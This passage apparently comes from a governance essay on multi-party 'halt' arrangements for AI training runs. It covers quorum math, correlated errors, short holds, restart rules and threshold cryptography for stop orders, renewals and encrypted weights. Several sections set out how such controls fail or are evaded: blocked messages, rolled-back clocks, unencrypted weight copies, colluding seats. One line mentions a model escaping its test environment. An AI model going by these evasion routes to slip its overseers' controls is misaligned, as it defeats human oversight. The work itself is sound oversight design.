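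But neither index is enough to choose a rule. The Banzhaf calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is implausible for parties that compete, share information or pay one another. Both indices also give a rule and its dual the same scores, as *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) explains. Two-of-seven and six-of-seven therefore both give every seat a score of one-seventh, although any two seats can force a halt under the first rule and block one under the second.

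Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, avoids this problem by measuring the power to initiate action separately from the power to prevent it. Seven seats can vote in 128 ways. If a halt needs a vote from every group, only 27 of these produce one, compared with 64 under the plain four-vote rule. Staff vote yes in all 27, so they could prevent every halt by withholding their vote, but they could turn only 27 of the other 101 combinations into a halt by adding it. The staff seat's third of the power is thus mostly power to block. Coleman found a similar problem in the United Nations Security Council, whose original structure left it nearly unable to act.

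### Who should have a seat?

These calculations treat each seat as independent, but one party may control several. A government that fills its own seat and appoints both evaluators controls three of the seven votes. It could halt any run alone under a plain three-vote rule and block any halt under a five-vote rule. A designer should therefore calculate f from the largest number of seats whose holders one party can appoint, pay or dismiss.

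Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing an outside supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They propose that all participating laboratories contribute to a common fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory pays its own supervisor. The person with the power to order a halt would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. They also cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on, because NASA doesn't regard any one kind of independence as sufficient.

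Rosenbacke and colleagues would let one person force a halt alone. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which proposes veto bodies for research, considers that dangerous because an individual may act out of bias, political motives or institutional self-interest. The argument for one person is that committees diffuse responsibility. A quorum could have the same weakness if every member waits for the others to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor's decisions not to act to be recorded and reviewed. A quorum could do this by recording who cast each vote and why, including votes against a halt.

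It is unclear whether laboratories should have seats, because a laboratory's seat makes a difference only when the vote concerns another laboratory's run. A laboratory can halt its own run without a vote. If it opposes a halt, its "no" has the same effect as an empty seat, since only votes in favour count toward the quorum. When the vote concerns another laboratory's run, it may profit from a false stop. Sastry and colleagues list regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible vote-holders within a country, but not laboratories. They want voters with an incentive to assess the risk accurately.

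On the other hand, laboratories understand the evidence best, and they may refuse to join an arrangement in which they have no say. But the voting rule can work without them. Removing the two laboratories from the example leaves five seats, and a quorum of three still prevents any two voters from forcing or blocking a halt. The remaining voters would need direct access to the evidence, or the laboratories could sway every vote without having a seat.

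## How large should the quorum be, and how fast must it act?

With five seats, a stop quorum of two, three or four keeps any one seat from forcing or blocking a halt. The seat holders can still decide wrongly under any of these quorums, so the choice among them depends on which mistakes each would lead to.

Suppose each of five seats votes to halt 80 percent of dangerous runs and 5 percent of safe ones, and errs independently of the others. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured real ones. The chance that exactly j seats vote to halt a dangerous run is C(5, j) × 0.8^j × 0.2^(5−j), where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j seats from five. The chances of exactly three, four and five votes are 20.48, 40.96 and 32.77 percent, so a quorum of three would halt 94.2 percent of dangerous runs. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 and 0.2 with 0.95 gives the rate of false stops.

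| Votes needed for a halt (k) | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False stops, per vote on a safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 0.00003% |

A quorum of two or three misses fewer dangers than a single seat and orders fewer needless pauses. A quorum of four misses more dangers than a single seat, and a unanimity rule misses two-thirds of dangers.

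### What each mistake costs

The best quorum depends on how common real dangers are and how much each error costs. Suppose that one vote in a hundred concerns a real danger. Out of 10,000 votes, 100 are then about dangerous runs and 9,900 about safe ones. Moving from a quorum of two to a quorum of three prevents about 212 false stops and misses about 5 more dangers, so the higher quorum is better if a missed stop costs less than about 41 false stops. Repeating the calculation for the other steps gives these ranges:

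| Cost of one missed stop | Best quorum out of five |
|---|---|
| Less than half a false stop | Four or five |
| 0.5 to 41 false stops | Three |
| 41 to 3,150 false stops | Two |
| More than 3,150 false stops | One |

The ranges are wide, so the parties can disagree widely about the harms and still agree on a quorum. They may want different quorums for different decisions. Delaying the release of a model's weights means losing some weeks, but nobody can recall the weights once they are released, so a low quorum makes sense. If hospitals depend on a hosted model, a false stop does more harm, and the developer can still withdraw the model later, so a higher quorum makes more sense.

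Accuracy can conflict with protection against collusion. If a missed stop does as much harm as 1,000 false ones, a quorum of two is the best option in the table, but the holders of two seats could then collude to halt any run. Adding seats eases this conflict. With seven seats and a quorum of three, no two seats can force or block a halt. At the same individual error rates, the group also catches 99.5 percent of dangers with 0.4 percent false stops, and both figures are better than with two votes out of five.

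These rates apply to each vote, so the chance of a false stop grows with the number of votes. If five seat holders voted every day of a 54-day training run, a safe run would have a 71 percent chance of at least one false stop under a quorum of two, and a 6 percent chance under a quorum of three. These figures assume that each day's errors are independent. A seat holder that had already looked into a harmless oddity would probably not vote to halt over it again, so the true figures would be lower.

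### The jury theorem and its conditions

Extra seats can make a group's decisions more accurate. The Condorcet jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, covers a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters err independently and all have the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. When each voter is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time with three voters, 94.2 percent with five and 96.7 percent with seven.

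When voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes a majority vote less accurate. Five seats that each recognise only 40 percent of dangers would catch 32 percent by majority vote. Their detection rates could easily be that low for an unfamiliar kind of danger. Lowering the quorum to two votes out of five would catch 66 percent, and false stops would stay at the 2.3 percent in the first table.

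The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct. Seat holders who agree about the evidence may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and adding voters can't settle that. But independence is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice.

### Shared blind spots

If the laboratory withholds the logs that would reveal 10 percent of dangers, every seat misses those dangers, so the group can't catch more than 90 percent under any quorum. The table compares this case with one in which all errors are independent. In both columns each seat catches 80 percent of all dangers, which in the second column, where logs are withheld, means 89 percent of the visible ones.

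| Votes needed for a halt (k) | Dangers caught, independent errors | Dangers caught, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 49.9% |

With a quorum of two, missed stops become fifteen times as common. High quorums do somewhat better than before, because seat holders who see the same things agree more often. But lowering the quorum from three to one now gains only one percentage point, and adding seats can't raise the ceiling. Giving seat holders access to the missing logs would help far more.

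False alarms can also have a shared cause. If a bug in the laboratory's monitor leads all five seats to vote for a halt in 2 percent of votes on safe runs, no quorum can bring the rate of false stops below 2 percent. A unanimous vote to halt may then be weaker evidence of danger than a split one. With the other error rates unchanged, a unanimous vote to halt is about 16 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, while a four-to-one vote to halt is more than 10,000 times as likely.

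Engineers face the same problem when they protect dangerous machinery with several sensors. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a note from the industrial safety consultancy Kenexis, explains that two-out-of-three voting shuts a process down when two of its three devices signal a shutdown. Designers choose a voting rule by weighing the safety they need against the rate and cost of false stops, known as "spurious" trips.

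Nuclear reactors commonly use two-out-of-three or two-out-of-four voting to decide when to drop the control rods that stop the chain reaction, so one broken sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. If each of three sensors independently failed one time in a thousand, two or more would fail together about three times in a million.

Shared causes matter much more than such coincidences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* reviewed about 15,000 events at American reactors from 1984 to 1995. It estimated that the automatic system would fail about 22 of every million times it was needed to shut down a reactor. It attributed about 95 percent of that risk to common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several similar parts. Nearly half the risk came from two circuit cards of the same design, one on each of two parallel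 paths. Maintenance work had disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, while the reactor was off. These estimates come from a model of component failures, because complete failures are too rare to count.

The same study found that a manual shutdown by the operator would reduce the risk by about 75 percent, mainly because the operator's signal bypasses those two cards. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1999) found a smaller benefit of about 55 percent at General Electric reactors, where the operator's signal passes through some of the same relays as the automatic signal and depends on the same valves. A second path therefore helps only as far as it avoids the parts the first path uses.

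Software makes shared failures harder to notice in time, because copies of the same program can all fail at once. Designers of older analogue systems could usually assume that shared failures would develop slowly, through corrosion or wear, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on computer-based protection systems.

In a shared halt, evidence that doesn't pass through the laboratory's monitor would play the role of the operator's separate signal. An evaluator could run its own tests, staff could report directly to the other seat holders, and a cloud operator could supply its own records of network traffic.

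Seat holders with separate evidence may still make the same mistakes if they use similar AI models to read it. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as judging whether a program or a mathematical solution was correct. Asking one model several times barely helped, because it repeated its mistakes. Errors were also correlated across open-weight models from different families, averaging about 0.6 on the underlying scale of the paper's statistical model. By the paper's formula, if each voter is wrong 20 percent of the time and errors are that strongly correlated, a majority vote would be wrong about 14 percent of the time even with an unlimited number of voters.

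In Li and Hai's tests on held-out cases, choosing a threshold based on how serious each of the two errors is reduced the average loss by 13 percent compared with a simple majority. Accounting for correlated errors as well brought the reduction to 16 percent. Their voters were AI models answering benchmark questions, which differ greatly from institutions with interests of their own, but the result suggests deciding how serious each error is before refining the quorum.

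Organisers could measure an arrangement's error rates through drills. They would send the seats a mix of real past incidents and harmless alerts, then record which seats voted for a halt and which mistakes they shared. Eide and colleagues believed that a rule requiring General Electric plants to test a tenth of their control rods every four months had helped expose shared faults before they became catastrophic.

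### A short hold before the vote

A quorum may also be too slow. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of violations by AI agents before they happened, but only 3.7 steps ahead on average. An agent could take those steps before most voters had opened the alert. OpenAI gives its own teams 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm, and rival organisations in several time zones are unlikely to be faster.

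A two-stage rule separates the urgent decision to pause from the harder decision to stay paused. One seat or a small group can impose a hold, a short halt that lapses unless a quorum extends it. For example, any one of five seats could stop a run for 24 hours, but keeping it stopped would take three votes. Some blockchains similarly divide power between a small emergency council and a wider vote.

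This relaxes the second condition of the design goal, because one party can force a halt alone, but only for the length of the hold. The third condition is still met, because no single seat can prevent a hold or block its extension. If a one-day hold gives one party too much power, the rule could require two seats to start one, though this would be slower.

At the error rates in the first table, a one-seat hold would catch nearly every danger but would also interrupt 22.6 percent of the safe runs that the seats reviewed. Most of those runs would resume a day later. The hold improves the final decision only if the seats use the time to investigate, since seats that vote on the same evidence will make the same mistakes. If a day's work raised each seat's detection rate from 80 to 95 percent, three votes out of five would catch 99.9 percent of the dangers that had prompted a hold.

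Repeated holds could add up to a long pause. One 24-hour hold adds about 2 percent to a 54-day run, but five seats each placing one in succession could add about 9 percent, and a single seat able to renew its own hold could stop the run indefinitely.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission once did something similar. It may suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing. In the 1970s it issued such orders back to back against Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of misconduct, and twice stopped trading for more than a year, the second time with 37 orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that one set of circumstances could justify only one ten-day suspension, even if the commission reconsidered the need for it each time. The court saw the ten days as time to prepare a longer remedy with proper safeguards. It decided the case even though the suspensions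 had ended, because orders this short would otherwise always lapse before a court could review them.

The parties sharing the power to halt could adopt the same limit of one hold for each set of facts, and review every hold afterwards, including those that lapsed. But someone would have to decide which facts were new. Perez recounts that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court blocked a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and the Interior Department replaced it with another to the same effect. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. A simpler limit would avoid this dispute by requiring one seat for the first hold on a run, two for a second within 30 days, and the full quorum for any further hold.

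The laboratory could abuse a short hold as well, by delivering its logs slowly until the time ran out. To prevent this, the rules could start the clock only once the seat holders have the logs. But then a seat holder could prolong the hold by asking for more files, so the rules would also have to list in advance what the laboratory must hand over.

### Triggers set in advance

A hold can also begin without a vote. US stock exchanges have used automatic circuit breakers since the crash of 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. In March 2020 the first threshold halted the market on four days, and trading resumed each time without a vote.

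China had less success in January 2016 with circuit breakers set at 5 and 7 percent. Investors apparently hurried to sell before trading halted, and on January 7 the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the system after four trading days. A laboratory might react similarly to a known trigger, by doing its riskiest work early or adjusting a model to score just below the threshold.

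Clinical trials combine preset thresholds with human judgement. An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians examines interim results that the researchers running the trial usually can't see. Before the trial starts, its protocol specifies how much evidence of benefit or harm would normally justify stopping. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm has about a 14 percent chance if the board applies it five times as results accumulate, so the board requires stronger evidence at each look than it would for a single test. The protocol often requires less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

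In 2002 the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative recommended stopping a trial of combined hormone therapy about three years early, after breast cancer cases crossed the boundary for harm. The sponsor agreed. Sponsors usually have the final say, so a monitoring board alone would not meet the third condition of the design goal. But the board sees the crucial data before the sponsor does, an advantage that the parties holding seats in an AI arrangement would lack.

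During a training run, a model's attempt to reach a machine outside its test environment might trigger an automatic hold. The seat holders would then decide whether to extend it. Automatic holds suit events that software can recognise reliably. Seat holders would still need the power to start a hold, because nobody can list every danger in advance.

### When nobody presses the button

Seat holders may also wait for one another to act, as riders perhaps did in the fatal Boston-area escalator accident that Perez describes. Two riders briefly tugged at the trapped man, then left. Nobody called for help for about twenty minutes, and the escalator kept running until a transit employee stopped it at 5:21 a.m.

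Diffused responsibility may not be the whole explanation, since riders may not have thought of the button. Bystanders often help. Perez cites a study in which at least one person intervened in nine out of ten of the public conflicts examined. After the death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they suggest that people act faster when they know they are responsible for acting.

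Game theory gives a reason to expect the same problem among seats. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone gains b if at least one person acts, but whoever acts loses c. For a seat, that loss might come from angering a laboratory or a minister. In the equilibrium where all n players use the same strategy, the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If c is a tenth of b, that chance is 1 percent with two seats and 5.6 percent with five. The 99.97 percent detection rate for a one-vote rule depends on every seat acting on what it sees, and this model suggests that some might not.

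Training and clear rules don't fully solve the problem. According to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require, even though pilots have the authority and skill to abandon the landing.

A rota would make one seat responsible at a time. After each serious alert, the seat on duty would have a fixed period to either start a hold or record its reasons for declining. If it did neither, a hold would start automatically. The other seats would keep the power to start a hold, so the seat on duty couldn't suppress an alert through bias or error.

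### Who may restart, and on what evidence?

A hold lapses on its own, but a longer halt needs a rule for restarting. Aviation regulators usually ask for proof of a repair. After two battery incidents in January 2013, American operators had to modify the battery system of each Boeing 787 before flying it again. Perez points out that neither that grounding nor the later 737 MAX grounding had an end date or depended on the accident investigation being completed. Fable 5 also returned after a repair, though nobody had set the terms for its return beforehand.

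Requiring proof of repair before lifting a halt works if somebody knows what went wrong. The laboratory could show what produced a false alert, and an evaluator could test the replacement for a failed safeguard. But if nobody can explain the behaviour that caused the halt, the laboratory can't demonstrate a repair, and the halt might never end.

Perez proposes that emergency orders to halt AI systems should state their reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that those conditions are met. The orders would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that they were necessary. American environmental law similarly limits some emergency orders to sixty days. Expiry protects a laboratory from an endless halt, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to wait instead of fixing the problem.

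A stopped system still needs care. Perez describes a freight train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in 2013. Firefighters putting out a fire shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. During a halt to a training run, somebody has to secure the checkpoints so that the laboratory can't continue the run elsewhere, and preserve the logs as evidence for deciding whether to restart.

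The number of votes needed to lift a halt also affects who holds power. Suppose k of n seats can order a halt and r can lift it. If r is n − k or less, the seats that opposed the halt can reverse it immediately, so r must be at least n − k + 1. To stop f colluding seats from prolonging a halt alone, r can be at most n − f. In the seven-seat example, a three-vote halt that is safe against any two colluders needs exactly five votes to lift. The next table shows the effect with five seats and a three-vote halt.

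| Votes needed to restart (r) | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | The two seats that opposed the halt can lift it at once |
| 3 | Any three seats can keep the halt in place |
| 4 | Any two seats can keep it in place |
| 5 | Any one seat can keep it in place |

If a restart requires four votes, two parties that could not have ordered a halt by themselves can keep one in place after a third party changes its mind. They could use that power to protect the public or to demand concessions unrelated to safety. A high threshold is easiest to justify when a mistaken restart could do irreversible harm. One compromise would start the threshold at four votes and lower it to three after 60 days unless new evidence of danger appeared.

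Vacant seats also make the thresholds harder to reach. If one of five seats is empty, a three-vote halt needs three of the remaining four members, and at the error rates in the first table the share of dangers caught falls from 94 to 82 percent. With two empty seats it falls to 51 percent, and a four-vote restart becomes impossible. Whoever appoints the members could therefore weaken the power to halt, or make an existing halt permanent, by leaving seats empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. It lost the ability to take new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments.

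Lowering the quorum to match the number of occupied seats would keep the system working, but it would reward a party for emptying its opponents' seats. It would be safer for each seatholder to name a deputy in advance, who would take over automatically if the seat became vacant. The thresholds would then stay the same.

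## What can threshold cryptography enforce?

Threshold cryptography removes the need for someone to count the seats' votes and send the result to the machines. It divides a secret key among the seats so that only a quorum can use it, and anyone can check afterwards that a quorum did. If the laboratory counted the votes instead, it could ignore a vote it disliked, and a government could announce a quorum that never existed.

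### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Padlocks can do this, but every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and that lock must be different for each group. This takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

To let any three of five seats recover a secret, Shamir's method uses a parabola whose value at zero is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. Each seat gets one point on the parabola. Any three points determine the parabola, but many parabolas pass through any two.

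Suppose the secret is 7 and the parabola is f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

| Seat (x) | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Key share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 51 | 0 |
| 5 | 72 | 4 |

Every parabola satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). The holders of seats 1, 2 and 3 therefore calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 0 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The holders of any other three seats get the same answer with different multipliers.

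Seats 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the secret is 24 plus whatever seat 3 holds. Seat 3 could hold any of 17 numbers, and each would give a different secret. If it held 10, the secret would be 34, or 0 modulo 17, and the parabola 5x + 7x² would fit both of their shares. Because the coefficients are random, all 17 secrets are equally likely, so two shares reveal nothing about the secret. Real schemes use primes with more than 70 digits, so guessing is hopeless. Faster computers don't help, because two shares don't contain enough information to determine the secret.

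Shamir pointed out the advantages of setting n at 2k − 1, as in a three-of-five scheme. The key can still be recovered if two seats lose their shares, and it stays secret even if a thief then steals two of the remaining three.

### Using a key without rebuilding it

A digital signature is a number that the holder of a private key calculates from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and it stops being valid if the message changes. If each seat holds a share of a private key, a valid signature on an order to halt proves that a quorum's key shares were used to produce it.

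Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques electronically. Any three executives insert their cards into a device, which rebuilds the private key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device briefly contains the whole key, so whoever controls the device can copy the key and sign alone from then on. If a laboratory hosted the device, it could copy the key during the first vote and become the sole holder of the power to halt.

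A threshold signature avoids this, because the seats never bring their shares together. Each seat uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts add up to the whole. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method.

The main step in computing a Schnorr signature is multiplying the private key by a challenge, a number that depends on the message. Suppose the challenge is 5. Seats 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1, as before, and then by 5. They get 180, −60 and 0, or 10, 8 and 0 modulo 17. The total is 18, or 1 modulo 17. Multiplying the full key by the challenge gives the same result, since 7 × 5 = 35 is also 1 modulo 17, but the seats can compute it without anyone knowing the full key.

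If the seats sent those numbers openly, anyone could divide out the multipliers and learn their shares. Each seat therefore adds a nonce, a secret random number that it uses only once. With nonces of 2, 9 and 11, the seats would send 12, 0 and 11, which add up to 6 modulo 17. Anyone can check this sum against the public key and a public commitment to the nonces (a value that fixes them without revealing them).

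The seats also need to create the key. A trusted dealer could generate it and hand out the shares, but the dealer would know the key. In distributed key generation, each seat deals a secret of its own. It picks a random parabola, keeps one point and sends one to each of the others. Each seat then adds its five points to get its share of a key that equals the sum of the five secrets. If those secrets were 2, 11, 5, 9 and 14, the key would be 41, or 7 modulo 17, and no seat would have seen it. Each seat also publishes commitments to its coefficients so the others can detect a false point.

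Signing with FROST takes two rounds. In the first, each seat generates two nonces and publishes commitments to them. In the second, a coordinator sends the participating seats the message and everyone's commitments. Each seat checks these, returns its part of the signature and deletes its nonces. The coordinator adds up the parts. The second nonce helps tie each part to one message and one group of signers, so an attacker can't combine parts from different sessions into a forgery.

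Because the first round doesn't depend on the message, seats could publish a stock of commitments in advance and sign an urgent stop order in a single exchange. But a seat that restored its computer from a backup and reused old nonces could give away its share.

A finished FROST signature looks like one from a single key holder. A simple machine can check it with standard software, but the signature doesn't show which seats signed. Holding seats accountable for their votes would require recording those votes separately.

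### Looking after the shares

A thief could steal three shares one at a time. Garrett (*What do we do with keys?*, 2026) guesses that extracting a key from a TPM, a security chip found in many computers, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If the seats kept their shares in such chips, stealing three might cost around $100,000, which is very little compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions.

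Shamir's remedy is to refresh the shares by switching to a new parabola with the same value at zero. In the example, the seats could add the parabola 4x + x², which is zero when x is zero. Their shares would become 0, 16, 4, 15 and 15, but the secret would still be 7. A thief with the old shares of seats 1 and 2 and the new share of seat 3 would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 4 = 28, or 11 modulo 17, instead of 7. The seats can generate the added parabola jointly, so that nobody controls it. The public key stays the same, so the machines that check signatures need no update.

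A refresh protects the key only if the seats delete their old shares, because any three seats that keep them can still sign with the same key.

Replacing a member also depends on deleting old shares. The continuing members create new shares for themselves and the successor, but the departing member still has an old one. Under a three-of-five rule, that share is harmless as long as people who would help misuse it hold no more than one other old share in total. If the members can't trust one another to delete old shares, they need a new key, and every machine that checks signatures must be updated to accept the new public key and reject the old one.

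Lost shares are easier to deal with, because any three seats can jointly recalculate a missing share without revealing their own. If three of the five shares are lost, however, the key is gone, and nobody could sign a stop order or decrypt weights locked with that key. A run that needed renewals would halt and stay halted.

Members may also refuse to sign. Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that one participant can make a signing attempt fail by staying silent or sending a false part. The coordinator can identify a false part by checking it against that seat's own public key. Silence is harder to attribute because the message may have been lost, so the coordinator needs a deadline after which it tries again without the silent seat. With three honest seats out of five and a working network, each failed attempt exposes at least one of the two saboteurs, so signing succeeds by the third attempt.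 With a one-minute deadline, the saboteurs could delay a stop order by about two minutes.

### Rules that require several groups

Shamir also showed how to give some people more power than others. In his example, a company president gets three shares, each vice-president gets two and every other executive gets one. If signing a cheque takes three shares, the president can sign alone. This is weighted voting, which can't express every reasonable rule.

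Splitting the key into a sum, a + b, avoids this problem. Under the grouped rule for seven seats, a halt needs three votes from at least two of three groups: the laboratories and staff, the evaluators, and the governments. The first part, a, is divided among all seven seats so that any three can recover it. The second part, b, is divided among the three groups so that any two groups can recover it, and every member holds a copy of their group's share.

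Three seats from different groups can then recover both numbers. The laboratories and staff can recover a but not b, because they all hold the same share of b. One evaluator and one government can recover b but not a. Each seat stores only two numbers, whereas dividing the key separately for each of the 34 sets of three seats that can order a halt would give each seat 14 or 15.

The same approach works for any simple game if each weighted vote in the rule gets its own part of the sum. Very complicated rules may need too many parts to be practical. FROST covers only plain thresholds, but the seats could hold two FROST keys, one for each condition, and the machines could require both signatures.

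### Stop orders, renewals and encrypted weights

A signed stop order should name the run or deployment that machines must halt and carry a serial number that they accept only once. Without the serial number, anyone who kept a copy could resend the order after a restart and cause a false stop. If restarting requires more votes than halting, the seats need a second key with a higher threshold. A hold that one seat can impose needs only that seat's signature.

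A machine that never receives the pause order keeps running. This is a serious weakness if the laboratory controls the network, because the laboratory can block the order and deny that it arrived.

Renewals reverse the default, so a machine that receives no renewal halts. The laboratory gains nothing by blocking messages, but anyone else who can cut the connection can force a halt. If a renewal needs three signatures out of five, any three signers can also stop the run by refusing to sign.

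The seats must also choose how long a renewal lasts. If they issue one every six hours and each is valid for 24, the run can survive an outage of about 18 hours, but it can also continue for up to 24 hours after the seats decide to stop it. Shorter renewals stop a dangerous run sooner but make outages more disruptive. The seats could combine the two designs by using stop orders in emergencies and letting renewals expire as a backup if somebody blocks the orders.

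A laboratory might try to make expired renewals appear valid by setting back a machine's clock. The machine can prevent this by including a fresh random number in each request and requiring the seats to sign that number. A stored renewal then won't match the next request. This works only if the laboratory can't alter the machine's software.

To put the weights under joint control, the laboratory encrypts them with a data key, then encrypts the data key so that only a quorum can unlock it. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026) explains that threshold schemes can decrypt, as well as sign, without reconstructing the shared key. But decryption produces an ordinary data key, which the machine uses to unlock the weights because it needs them in readable form to do its calculations. The seats still have their shared key, but they no longer control the unlocked copy.

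A refusal therefore takes effect only when a machine next has to load the weights. During training, a machine can save encrypted checkpoints without approval, since encryption needs only the public key. Loading a checkpoint after a failure would need a quorum's approval. The 512-chip run described earlier, with 15 to 30 failures in five days, would need about three to six approvals a day if each failure meant reloading. The seats would probably automate these approvals or let the machines keep the data key in memory, and either choice would weaken their control.

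The laboratory also creates the weights, so unless the hardware prevents it, an engineer can save an unencrypted copy before the seats have any control.

| What goes wrong | Stop order | Renewal | Key to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages don't get through | The run continues | The run halts when the last renewal expires | Loaded copies keep running, but nobody can load another |
| Enough seats to sign or decrypt collude | They can halt a sound run | They can keep a dangerous run going | They can secretly decrypt any copy they obtain |
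| A blocking group colludes | It can prevent a halt | It can halt a sound run | It can lock everyone out |
| Someone already has a decrypted copy | The order has no effect on machines that don't check for it | The copy runs on any machine that doesn't need renewals | The key gives no control over that copy |

Collusion does the most lasting harm when it is used to decrypt the weights, because the seats can lift a false stop but can't take back a decrypted copy. This favors a higher quorum for decryption, but if four of five seats must agree, any two can keep a laboratory from using its own model. The seats could also permanently retire a dangerous model by destroying enough shares, if no unencrypted copy existed. Doing so could conflict with the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a company subject to it to preserve the weights of a system it has been ordered to stop.

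In all of these uses, cryptography proves who authorised an instruction. It cannot force an unmodified machine to carry out the instruction or ensure that the seat holders judge well. An ordinary server will run a model without authorisation, and engineers who control its software can remove any added check. If three seat holders misread a log and vote for a halt, the signature on their mistaken order will be valid. A signature is still useful in a dispute, because a court can use it to confirm that the order was genuine.

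### Are the tools ready?

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards much of the world follows, asked researchers to submit threshold schemes. NIST (2026) described the aim as gathering public reference material, so a submission would have to go through further steps before it could become a standard.

By October, research teams had submitted 60 previews, including one for FROST, according to NIST's list of entries. These cover signatures, key generation, decryption and calculation on encrypted data. Each team that continues must supply a full specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST will analyze these packages after teams submit them, but in late November it had yet to confirm the deadlines.

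FROST relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST has standardised post-quantum replacements, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for establishing shared encryption keys. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Sharing an ML-DSA key is harder than sharing a Schnorr key. An ML-DSA signer produces a candidate signature, checks whether it would leak information about the private key, and starts again if it would. *TALUS* (2026) explains that this check depends on the private key, so seats that each hold only a share of the key have to run it together, which takes several rounds of messages. Its design avoids the joint check by testing a different condition during preparation, before there is a message to sign.

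Another approach hides the leak under a lot of random noise. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that this enlarges signatures to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and that standard software can't verify them. The paper also found that no earlier scheme combined standard signatures with practical success rates for quorums of 9 to 32. That gap hardly matters here, since an arrangement with five or seven seats would need a quorum of three or four.

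Three entries on NIST's list, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, cover threshold ML-DSA. The Mithril and TALUS teams reported patents or pending patents that may apply. Other entries split the signing key for FALCON, another lattice scheme, or for signatures built from hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint.

A simpler option already works for stop orders and renewals. Each seat can have its own ML-DSA key, and the machine can count valid signatures until it reaches the quorum. This needs no distributed key generation, and everybody can see which seats signed. The internet company Cloudflare lists a signature size of 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme. But three ML-DSA signatures of that size total only 7,260 bytes, which is trivial for a stop order.

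The drawback is that the machine has to store every member's public key and be updated whenever a member is replaced. With a threshold signature, it stores one public key that stays the same when members change. If a threshold scheme produces standard ML-DSA signatures, hardware that can verify ordinary ML-DSA today could later accept orders signed with that scheme, so designers don't have to wait for NIST to finish.

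### Keys in long-lived hardware

A mathematical break in the signature scheme would defeat the quorum, because an attacker could calculate the shared private key from the public key without stealing any shares. Refreshing the shares wouldn't help, since that leaves the private key unchanged. With that key, the attacker could forge stop orders or keep signing renewals.

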